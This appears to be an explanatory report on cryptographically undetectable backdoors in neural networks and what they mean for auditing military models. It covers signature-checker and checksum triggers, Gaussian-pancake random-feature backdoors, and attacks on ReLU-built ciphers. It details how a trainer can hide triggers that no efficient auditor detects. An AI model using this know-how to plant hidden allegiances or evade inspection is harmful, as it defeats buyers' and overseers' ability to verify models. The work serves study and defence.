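# Undetectable backdoors in neural networks: the cryptographic results and what they mean for certifying military models

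## What a backdoor is and what it means for an auditor to miss it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output on inputs that someone has prepared using a secret. On every other input, the model works as its buyer expects. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that, in certain settings, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model will find. The proofs matter to anyone who relies on models that someone else trained, including armed forces.

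Suppose a contractor delivers a model that sorts vehicles in reconnaissance images into hostile and friendly. The armed force tests it on ten thousand of its own images, and 97% of the answers are right. The buyer also worries that a group of officers planning a coup may have arranged with somebody at the contractor for the model to label a truck friendly if it has a certain pattern of paint. A backdoor like this, which makes a model serve a person or faction outside the lawful chain of command, is a planted allegiance. None of the test images shows the pattern, so the score would be 97% with or without the backdoor.

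Intelligence agencies have worried about backdoors for some years, and IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme on them in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes backdoors that stay dormant in normal testing and activate only when a particular trigger appears. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. In this report, an auditor is anyone with similarly limited access who examines a finished model to decide whether it has a backdoor.

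### Networks, triggers and keys

The vehicle model is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function to the total. The layout of the layers is called the architecture. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over many passes through labelled examples, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a programmer can't read them like code. Training also uses random numbers, so two honest runs on the same data can give different weights, which leaves an auditor with no single correct file to compare a delivery with.

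*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of how a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor. In its setting, a user sends an architecture and training data to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if their accuracy on held-back examples clears a threshold. The trainer adds examples with a trigger and a wrong label to the training data. The paper's street-sign network mistook stop signs bearing a special sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, for speed-limit signs, but its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

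A trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that activates a backdoor. The Post-it is a fixed object, and anyone who notices it can use it. A more careful attacker has a backdoor key, a secret that lets its holder produce triggers for whatever input is at hand. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) compares the key to a password and describes the crudest version, in which the model checks the least significant bits of the input against a stored password and, on a match, outputs whatever answer the neighbouring bits encode. In an image, a change that small is invisible. But the password is stored in the model in plain form, so anyone who opens the file can find and use the backdoor, and preventing that requires cryptography.

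Honest models have similar weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model treats it wrongly, whether or not anyone planted the weakness. *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of lecture notes (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), gives a geometrical argument for expecting adversarial examples when inputs are made of n independent random bits. If a classifier errs on even 1% of all such inputs, almost every input lies within roughly √n bit-flips of one it gets wrong. For an input of a million bits, that is on the order of a thousand flips. Real images are not independent random bits, so the argument makes adversarial examples plausible there but does not prove that they exist.

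*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that began the cryptographic work, explains how a planted backdoor gives its owner more than adversarial examples do. Anyone can in principle find and exploit an adversarial example, but making a trigger requires the key. A dishonest trainer can also put a backdoor into a model that would have had no adversarial examples if trained honestly. Finally, a backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input, about d^ε for some small ε, where d is the number of coordinates in the input, compared with about √d for an adversarial example. With a million coordinates and ε = 1/4, and ignoring constants, the change is about 32 for the backdoor and 1,000 for the adversarial example.

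The overlap still makes an auditor's job harder. An auditor who finds that small changes flip the model's answers has found a weakness but hasn't shown that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues ran into this problem with what they call natural Trojans, which are false shortcuts that honest training can leave in a model, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit these much like planted triggers.

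### Backdoor, Activate and Train

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate, and compare it with an honest algorithm, Train.

Train draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h, which gives each input the label +1 or −1 (friendly or hostile, say). Backdoor is the dishonest trainer's substitute for it. It draws examples from the same distribution and returns both a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key. The key-holder runs Activate later, in the field. Given an input x and the key, Activate returns a new input x′ that lies within a fixed distance of x and gets the opposite label:

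h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

In a companion definition for models that output a number between −1 and +1, the key-holder also chooses which end the output should go to.

The crude password model meets the definition so far. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, whatever the data distribution, no efficient auditor can tell the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. If Train gives accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, since otherwise an accuracy test would separate them. Inputs that are triggers by accident must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The armed force could not have determined whether the model had a backdoor by testing it on ten thousand images, or even ten million.

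How hard this standard is to meet depends on what the auditor may look at, and the 2022 paper distinguishes three levels of access:

- With statistics only, the auditor sees averages over the data distribution, such as an error rate, computed from the model's outputs and the true labels. A contractor who supplies a table of test scores and nothing else gives this much.
- With black-box access, the auditor can submit any inputs it likes, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and read the outputs. This is the position of a buyer whose contractor keeps the model on its own servers.
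- With white-box access, the auditor has the full architecture and all the weights, because the contractor has handed over the files. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give the auditor the training data as well.

An auditor who holds the weights can also run the model, so a backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access is undetectable with black-box access too. The reverse fails. The simplest construction of 2022, which opens to a digital signature, survives any efficient black-box test, but someone who reads the weights may be able to see the part of the network that checks the signature. (Security papers often use "black-box" and "white-box" for what the attacker can see. In this literature the terms describe the auditor.)

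### The guessing game

Cryptographers make "cannot tell apart" precise with a game. A referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee runs Train and gives the auditor the resulting model. If it lands tails, the referee runs Backdoor instead and gives the auditor the model but not the key. The auditor examines the model by any efficient method and guesses how the coin landed.

Guessing blind wins half the time, so what counts is how far an auditor departs from one half. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, write the auditor's advantage as

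advantage = |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|

An auditor who is right 50.1% of the time has an advantage of 0.002, and one who is right 90% of the time has an advantage of 0.8. The formula takes the absolute value because the buyer can reverse the verdicts of an auditor who is nearly always wrong, which makes that auditor as useful as one who is nearly always right.

The auditor's advantage is also the gap between the rate at which it flags backdoored models and the rate at which it flags clean ones. An auditor that flags every model never misses a backdoor, but its advantage is zero because it flags every clean model too. If an auditor flags 30% of clean models and 30.2% of backdoored ones, a flag gives the buyer almost no evidence of a backdoor, however sophisticated the auditor's tool is. Missing an undetectable backdoor doesn't mean the auditor was careless, because nothing it could efficiently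 compute from the model would have improved its guess by more than a negligible amount.

Two distributions of models are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient auditor's advantage is tiny, but definitions differ on how tiny. Goldwasser and colleagues require it to be negligible. This means that it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and every other fraction of that form as n grows, where n is the security parameter, a size such as key length that sets how hard the auditor's task is. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage tend to zero. The difference matters to a buyer who gets many models from one source, because evidence from separate models can add up, at most in proportion to their number. An advantage of 0.002 per model could therefore give an auditor good grounds for suspicion after several hundred models. If the advantage is negligible and n is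 large enough, no number of models that an auditor could feasibly examine would give such grounds.

The game ends before anyone uses the model, so undetectability in this sense does not settle whether a filter could recognise a trigger when it arrives, or whether some treatment could make the model safe without anyone determining whether it has a backdoor.

### Efficient auditors and hard problems

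In this literature, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This limit rules out brute-force search. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ a second would need around 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all.

Most of the guarantees hold only against an auditor with limited computing power, and cryptographers call them computational. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a construction that stays hidden without that limit. Its backdoored models and the honest ones come from nearly the same distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. Such an auditor could find a working key by exhaustive search, but this would not prove that someone had planted a backdoor, because honest models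 of the same kind also have working keys that nobody put there.

A computational guarantee depends on some task that efficient algorithms cannot do, and nobody has proved that a task of the right kind exists. Cryptographers therefore start from a hardness assumption, the unproved but widely tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. One such problem is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of very many dimensions. The proof uses a reduction, a method for turning any efficient auditor who wins the guessing game into an efficient algorithm that solves the hard problem. If the hardness assumption is true, it follows that no efficient auditor can win the game.

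"Any auditor" includes auditors that nobody has thought of yet, so a record of failed detectors cannot prove that a backdoor is undetectable. For years the field had little other evidence. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, looks for the smallest change that pushes images towards each label, and flags a network when one label needs an unusually small change. It works against small patches but can miss triggers spread over the whole image, such as a faint overlay or a warp. Choudhary and colleagues describe a general pattern in which each new defence exploits the traces that current attacks leave, and the next attacks suppress them.

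Goldwasser and colleagues call these exchanges cat-and-mouse games and attribute them to a lack of definitions and proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four who wrote the 2022 paper, compares the situation to cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when designers had working systems but no general theory of why they worked. The paper gave "undetectable" a precise meaning, but the exchanges continued, and IARPA extended its programme the same year.

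A statistical result gives a second reason to distrust claims of a universal detector. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no detector can work against every adversary without some built-in knowledge, explicit or implicit, of what the adversary does. The exception is data that can take only very few values. They add that detection can succeed in specific scenarios, and published results support this.

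The conclusion of a proof by reduction depends on its assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that researchers have scrutinised the lattice assumptions extensively while working to standardise encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and that neural networks, despite their successes elsewhere, have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme. Some backdoor proofs rest instead on the planted-clique problem, which is to detect a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. Researchers widely believe that this is hard too, but people with a practical interest in breaking it have not tested it as thoroughly. The theorems guarantee that efficient auditors fail as n increases, but they do not establish how large n must be to prevent a particular agency from finding a backdoor in a particular model.

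The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme gives its user two keys. The user signs a message by using the secret signing key to compute a string called the signature, and anyone can use the public checking key to confirm that the signature fits the message. Cryptographers believe that forging a valid signature on a new message without the signing key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their own choosing. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), which is a modest assumption because nearly all of cryptography needs them. According to Quanta Magazine, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first scheme with a fully rigorous security guarantee in 1988. Signatures are useful to a dishonest trainer because a model can contain the complete test for a valid signature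 without helping anyone forge one.

### The clean reference

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a clean reference, the distribution of models that honest training would produce. The guessing game draws its honest models from this distribution. Changing the reference can make a previously undetectable backdoor obvious, even though the backdoored model is the same.

If the buyer knew that honest training would yield one particular file, a byte-by-byte comparison would reveal any tampering with the weights. The random numbers used in training usually rule this out, and a dishonest trainer can use them to hide a backdoor. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The clean reference is the same algorithm run with honestly drawn random numbers. Training leaves the random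 weights in these shallow networks unchanged, so their honest distribution is a known bell curve, and "what honest training would produce" has an exact meaning.

Nobody can write that distribution down for a deep network whose weights have all changed during training, so Choudhary and colleagues build a substitute. They take a benign classifier and add a small amount of random noise to some of its weights. If the classifier separates its labels clearly enough, every noisy copy gives the same label as the original on every input. A sound detector that passes the original must therefore pass the copies too. No efficient detector can reliably tell the backdoored model from the noisy copies, so an efficient detector that passes the copies will also pass most backdoored models. This argument holds even though no honest trainer would produce the copies.

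That holds for a detector that must never reject a harmless model. An armed force does not have to meet this requirement and could refuse every model whose weights contain unexplained noise, even if that meant turning away some harmless ones. The theorem does not cover whether an auditor could see the noise.

Kalavasis and colleagues choose a reference that is further from ordinary practice. Their honest trainer trains a network and then obfuscates it, which means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but its inner workings are very hard to understand. They justify this by saying that companies want to protect trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that the honest models in this theorem are contrived because they must themselves contain obfuscated circuits. Both points can be right, and what the theorem means for a buyer depends on the form in which the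 network is delivered. A backdoored network does not stand out among other obfuscated networks, and although an obfuscated network may well look strange among ordinary ones, the auditor would still not know whether it had a backdoor. The theorem does not apply if the buyer's contract requires plain, unobfuscated weights.

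## Backdoors that open to a digital signature

The simplest of the 2022 constructions works on any model. It adds two parts to a finished classifier, a checker that tests each input for a secret mark and a switch that replaces the classifier's answer when the mark is there. Adding them requires neither the training data nor any influence over the training. In the vehicle example, the contractor could do it, as could anyone else who handles the file before the armed force receives it.

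### A checksum with a secret pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that uses no cryptography (their Theorem 5.3). An input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, shifted so that mid-grey is zero. The dishonest trainer divides the d positions into n blocks and picks a secret string of n random bits, one for each block. For every input, the checker computes each block's parity, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of non-negative numbers and 0 if it contains an even number. If all n parities match the secret string, the switch outputs the sign of one reserved number in the input. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's answer.

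To make a trigger, the key-holder first gives the reserved number the sign of the desired answer. Then, in every block with the wrong parity, the key-holder flips the sign of one other number. This takes at most n + 1 sign changes and leaves the size of every number the same. Any other number in the block works, so the key-holder can pick one close to zero, where a flip is hardly visible.

If n = 64, each parity has an even chance of matching, so a given input matches all of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An auditor who submitted a billion random inputs a second would need about 585 years, on average, to find a trigger. The chance that the armed force's ten thousand test images include one is less than 1 in 10¹⁵. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because an input that matches 63 blocks gets the same answer as one that matches none, so the auditor can't tell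 when an input is close. Goldwasser and colleagues have larger values in mind, such as n = 2,048. A trigger then changes up to 2,049 numbers, which is about 1.4% of the numbers in a colour image 224 pixels square.

The checksum fails against anyone who can inspect the network, because they can read the blocks and the secret string. It also fails against anyone who collects triggers. All triggers have the same n parities, so an observer who knows the blocks can compute the secret string from one trigger. With a large enough collection, an observer can learn to make triggers without inspecting the network.

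### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Theorem 5.4 keeps the switch but has the checker test a digital signature. The construction treats the input as a string of bits in three parts: w, which is nearly all of the input; y, a single bit; and σ, a stretch of n bits with room for a signature. From any classifier h, the dishonest trainer builds a backdoored model h̃:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

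h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The model contains the public key for checking signatures, and the secret signing key is the backdoor key. To make a trigger from an image, the key-holder chooses y, signs w together with y, and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, which can be the least significant bits of some pixels, as in the password model.

The key-holder chooses the model's output by setting the bit y before signing. Whatever the picture shows, the model outputs +1 (friendly) if y = 0 and −1 (hostile) if y = 1. The signature covers both w and y, so flipping y to turn a "friendly" trigger into a "hostile" one would make the signature invalid. A model with more than two labels would need a few more bits for the answer.

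Black-box testing fails because h̃ and h give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature. If an efficient auditor could find an input on which they differ, a forger with only the public checking key could build h̃, run the auditor on it, and read a valid signature out of the input it found. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient forger exists, so no such auditor exists.

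This argument holds even if the forger hands over the complete network, including the checking key, because the auditor would still have to forge a signature to find a difference. An engineer who has read the whole network and understands exactly how the backdoor works therefore cannot produce a trigger. Reading the model was enough to produce one with the checksum and with the stored password described earlier.

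### Why old triggers do not help to make new ones

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank, then secretly sells applicants small changes to their applications, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval. If the backdoor used a checksum, a group of customers could compare their purchases, work out how to make such changes, and sell them too. The signature version prevents this, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

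Definition 4.7 formalises non-replicability by comparing two attackers, each trying to output two nearby inputs that the model labels differently. Both have the model, but only the first can request triggers for inputs of its choice, and it can base each request on the results of earlier ones. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is an efficient attacker of the second kind whose probability of success differs only negligibly. The first attacker may not output a trigger it received, because pairing that trigger with a nearby input would nearly always work without showing that the attacker could make a new one.

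The definition has to be comparative because a model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. If the definition instead required that nobody who has seen triggers could find a new adversarial example, it might be impossible to satisfy.

The proof uses a strong form of signature security, in which an efficient attacker can't forge a signature on a new message or produce a second valid signature on a message that has already been signed. A new trigger would require one or the other, so whatever the attacker outputs must exploit some natural weakness of the classifier. An attacker without triggers could have found the same weakness by generating its own pair of keys, putting the new checking key into its copy of the model, and making as many practice triggers as it liked.

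Even if honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples, the backdoored version has one close to every input. No efficient search will find any of them without the key, so a certifier who tested robustness by searching for adversarial examples would pass the model.

Even when a backdoor is non-replicable, someone who intercepts a trigger can submit the same file again and get the same answer. The file would also help expose the backdoor, even to a buyer with only black-box access, because changing one signed bit restores the classifier's normal answer. Plotters who use such a backdoor therefore leave evidence each time, if the armed force keeps the inputs.

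### What the weights give away

A white-box auditor can see the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide in this construction. A vehicle classifier has no use for a circuit that tests signatures or a switch that lets this circuit overrule everything else. An auditor who recognised these parts could not make a trigger but wouldn't need one, since the buyer could refuse the model because of the checker alone.

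The paper describes a way to partly disguise the signature check. A trainer can rewrite any signature scheme so that the signature includes a full record of the checking computation. The network then only has to check many small steps in parallel and confirm that all are right, which takes a fixed number of layers however complicated the original check was. For some schemes based on lattice problems, four layers are enough, so a network that already has four or more gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues think such networks would look more natural, but they could not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. They left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable, and later work has tried to hide the checker by obfuscating the whole network. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training, so a buyer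 can't count on routine fine-tuning to remove one.

### A working version for image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers and measured how well it works. Their model consists of an ordinary network and a separate signature checker. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the image, at fixed positions. The message includes the image's true label, which the checker uses to make sure the model's answer is wrong.

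The main tests used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and two public collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). The unmodified network classified 92.26% of CIFAR-10 images and 80.11% of ImageNet images correctly. When the attacker put the signature in the wrong place, the backdoored model scored 92.29% and 80.11%. With a valid signature in the right place, its accuracy fell to 0.80% and 1.03%.

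The experiment assumes that the attacker can alter the raw image file, and a single wrong pixel kept the backdoor shut. In the vehicle example, paint on a truck cannot deliver several hundred exact bits through a camera, so the plotters would need somebody who could edit the images on their way to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less brittle, but they mean this as a defence against added noise and don't discuss photographed objects.

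Signature length also matters. A signature from Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes 512 bits and fits into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. One from Dilithium2, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits and fits only into the larger ImageNet pictures. Extracting it from those pictures took far longer than classifying them, up to 25.8 times longer with ResNet-18. The relative delay was smaller for bigger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel decoding to reduce it. Still, the model must check every input for a signature, so a buyer might notice the delay by timing the answers. The theorem does not cover this, because it assumes a black-box auditor who sees only the model's outputs and not how long they take.

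Ngo and colleagues also propose three benign uses for the same design:

- For watermarking, the owner of a model prepares a set of images with deliberately odd labels, and the model gives those labels only when someone supplies valid signatures. In the test, an auditor with the signatures got 100% agreement. Without them, agreement was 14% on the CIFAR-10 model and zero on the ImageNet model. Fine-tuning the classifier doesn't erase the watermark, but a thief who trains a new model on the old one's answers escapes it.
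- For authentication, the switch works the other way round, and the model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. Everyone else gets 9.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, which is about what guessing would achieve. Users have to submit their secret key with each query, a weakness that ordinary signature systems avoid.
- For ownership tracking, each customer's copy gives its own set of labels for the same test images, so the owner can trace a leaked copy. In a simulation with 100 customers, each copy matched its own labels perfectly and matched another customer's at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

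All three uses require that outsiders have only black-box access, since a thief with the files could remove the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar use in earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who put a signature check inside a classifier to protect it from adversarial examples. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that their backdoor, which is of a different kind, could serve as built-in proof of who trained a model.

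### When the inputs are real numbers

Ngo and colleagues could keep their checker outside the network. A trainer who delivers only weights has to build the checker from the network's own units, and this creates a problem that the 2022 proof does not address. Cryptographic algorithms work on zeros and ones, and their security guarantees assume that attackers submit only those values. A neural network accepts any real number, so an attacker can enter 0.3 or −7 where the algorithm expects a bit. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that such inputs can destroy a cipher's security and offers a remedy.

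Their work concerns networks made of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the slides of a talk on the joint paper, illustrates the problem with a function that is 1 for a single secret pattern of n bits and 0 for every other pattern. One ReLU can compute it. For the pattern 101, the formula is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

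Finding the secret pattern takes on the order of 2ⁿ tries if the inputs must be zeros and ones, but only n queries if they can be any real numbers. For each bit, the attacker sets every input to 0.5 and then raises that bit's input by n. A positive output means the bit is 1, and an output of zero means it is 0. The checksum backdoor also ends in a test for one secret pattern of n bits. If a trainer built that test from a ReLU and an auditor could feed it numbers directly, the auditor could find a 64-bit pattern in 64 queries instead of 585 years of guessing.

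Shamir says the 2022 paper considered only zeros and ones as inputs and was "technically correct" but "missed all the fun". His criticism is fair to the signature theorem as stated. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the theorem extends to real inputs, for example by treating the sign of each number as a bit. However, the sign jumps from one value to the other at zero, and a network of ReLUs can't reproduce that jump exactly because it computes a continuous function.

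Gerault and colleagues demonstrated their attack on AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k, so that the result is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. A natural way to do this with ReLUs is

ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

which equals the distance between x and k. The attacker enters a value slightly above 0 and then one slightly below. If k is 0, the distance is the same both times. If k is 1, it isn't, and the difference usually carries through to the final output. Sample runs in the code released with *Deep Neural Cryptography* recovered a complete key from 512 pairs of queries. Clipping the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 made the attacker switch to a different method, which took 4,096 pairs and also succeeded. Eurocrypt, the conference that published the paper, awarded it a badge for reproduced results. In an earlier version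 of the talk, Shamir says that the attack also works, with some changes, on networks that use smoother units than ReLUs.

It is less clear how much of a longer key the attack can recover. In the preprint *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, Kwangjo Kim (2026) reports full recovery for all three AES key lengths in experiments with 1,000 random keys. But in another preprint, *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) write that the known attacks recover only the first 128 bits of key material, and that their own extension to the next 128 bits of AES-256 needs about 2³⁹ queries.

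The remedy of Gerault and colleagues rounds inputs below about one third to 0 and inputs above about two thirds to 1. The rounding function is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 and must leave some band in between. An added part of the network forces the output to zero whenever any input falls inside that band. They prove that real-valued queries then reveal nothing about the key that queries with zeros and ones would not. The protection needs a fixed number of extra layers, and it slowed their AES network by 2.8% on single blocks of data and by 0.3% on batches of ten thousand.

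A signature checker contains no secret to extract, so the danger is forgery. The network might accept some string of fractional numbers as a signature even though no efficient attacker could find a valid string of bits. The attack on AES does not show that such strings exist for any signature scheme, but without protection the usual security proof does not rule them out. An auditor could use such a string to find the backdoor by black-box testing, or even to make triggers. According to Shamir, the protection restores the security guarantee, because anyone who finds real numbers that the protected checker accepts can convert them into an ordinary forged signature.

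That proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round every number. Kim and Lee recovered the key of a protected AES-128 network with 128 queries by using an input value that the network's rounding step fails to turn into a bit. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, so higher precision doesn't help. Clamping inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before that step blocks the attack, but they leave open whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. Their attack extracts a cipher key, so it does not transfer directly to a signature checker. Even so, the proof does not cover a checker that a dishonest trainer builds from ReLUs, because the model runs on rounded numbers.

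## Backdoors hidden in the random weights of shallow networks

The signature backdoor fails once someone reads the weights and notices the checker. Two further constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by adding nothing to the network. They use networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that honest training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. The key-holder can exploit the pattern, but no efficient auditor can tell the two distributions apart.

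Both networks have one hidden layer of units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit turns the input into a single number, called a feature, and the output layer combines the features into an answer.

### Cosine features

The main construction concerns Random Fourier Features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The input x is a list of d numbers. For each feature, the trainer draws a list g of d random numbers from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) and a random phase b between 0 and 1. The feature is

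φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here g·x is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of g and x and adds up the results. The cosine repeats every time g·x + b rises by 1, so only the fractional part of that number matters. Training then picks an output weight w for each of the m features, and the model's answer is the sign of

w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)

Inputs that are close together get similar features. This lets the model draw curved boundaries between classes even though training only fits a weighted sum of the features.

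The dishonest trainer first picks the backdoor key, a list of d numbers that are mostly zero, and then draws each g so that g·key is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the possible values of g lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the key's direction. Within each layer, the values spread out in the ordinary way. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the distribution along the key's direction as a mixture of narrow bell curves whose mixture weights also follow a bell curve.

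To make a trigger, the key-holder adds the key to the input. Suppose g·x + b is 0.10 for one feature, so the feature's value is cos(36°) = 0.809. If g·key is 3.5, adding the key raises 0.10 to 3.60, and the feature becomes −0.809. The three full turns have no effect, and the remaining half turn reverses the sign. Suppose a second feature starts at 0.30, where its value is −0.309, and its g·key is 1.5. Adding the key raises 0.30 to 1.80, and the feature becomes 0.309. With output weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the sum goes from 0.238 to −0.238, and the label changes from friendly to hostile.

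Because every feature flips, the sum flips regardless of the output weights. The theorem therefore covers any method of training the output layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. A buyer who replaced that layer with one trained on their own data would still have the backdoor.

The flip is slightly inexact because g·key is only close to a half-integer. If it were 3.501 in the first example, the feature would become −0.805. The proof therefore assumes that the weighted sum is never extremely close to zero on a valid input, and the trainer can make the layers thin enough that the errors do not matter. For inputs very near the boundary between labels, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using standard techniques for finding adversarial examples instead.

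### How large the trigger is

Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper states the result for any data distribution and any fixed whole number c. The trigger changes at most d^(1/c) of the numbers in the input. Its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 2d^(1/(2c)). The backdoor is undetectable with white-box access as long as at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. For an input of a million numbers, the formulas give:

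| c | Numbers changed, at most | Euclidean length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 11 |

A larger c makes the trigger smaller but weakens the protection at any given input size.

### From the network to lattice problems

If an efficient auditor could tell backdoored networks from honest ones, anyone could use that auditor to find out whether a batch of random lists came from the bell curve or from Gaussian pancakes. They would use the lists as the first layer, train the output layer as usual, and give the resulting network to the auditor. The honest and dishonest procedures differ only in where the lists come from, so the auditor's answer would also identify the source of the lists.

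The belief that pancakes are hard to recognise comes from the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. It is a variant of learning with errors (LWE), the basis of many lattice-based encryption schemes. In LWE, the solver must find a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations, each of which holds only approximately and up to multiples of a fixed number. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover the secret.

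In CLWE, the solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d numbers from the bell curve and z lies between 0 and 1. Either every z is random and has nothing to do with y, or

z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, e is a small random error, γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which of the two is the case. Pancakes appear when someone keeps only those y whose z is close to ½, because γ(y·s) is then close to a half-integer. The backdoor key is the direction s multiplied by γ. Bruna and colleagues had kept the y whose z is close to 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues moved the target to ½ because a shift of half a cycle is what reverses a cosine.

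Beneath CLWE are problems about lattices. A lattice consists of all the points that one can reach by adding whole-number multiples of n given vectors. The two problems that the theorem relies on are:

- In the gap shortest vector problem, the solver must decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in the lattice is shorter than some length l or at least α times l.
- In the shortest independent vectors problem, the solver must find n vectors of the lattice that point in independent directions, each at most α times as long as the longest vector in the best possible set.

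The factor α may grow like a fixed power of n, so rough answers are enough, but nobody knows an efficient classical or quantum algorithm for either problem. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating such problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. A trainer who picks a key at random can therefore rely on the difficulty of the worst cases. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler proof through LWE. Combined with earlier work, it yields an algorithm that does not need a quantum computer. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), researchers have also built public-key encryption on Gaussian pancakes, so an efficient way to detect them would break that encryption as well as expose this backdoor.

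Detectors that look for a direction in which a model's internal numbers have unusual variance fail here, because the pancakes have almost exactly the ordinary variance in every direction, including the key's. Before anyone had linked pancakes to lattices, researchers had shown that algorithms using only averages over the data need an enormous amount of work to detect distributions closely related to the pancakes. An auditor with unlimited computing power could still find the pattern by trying every possible key.

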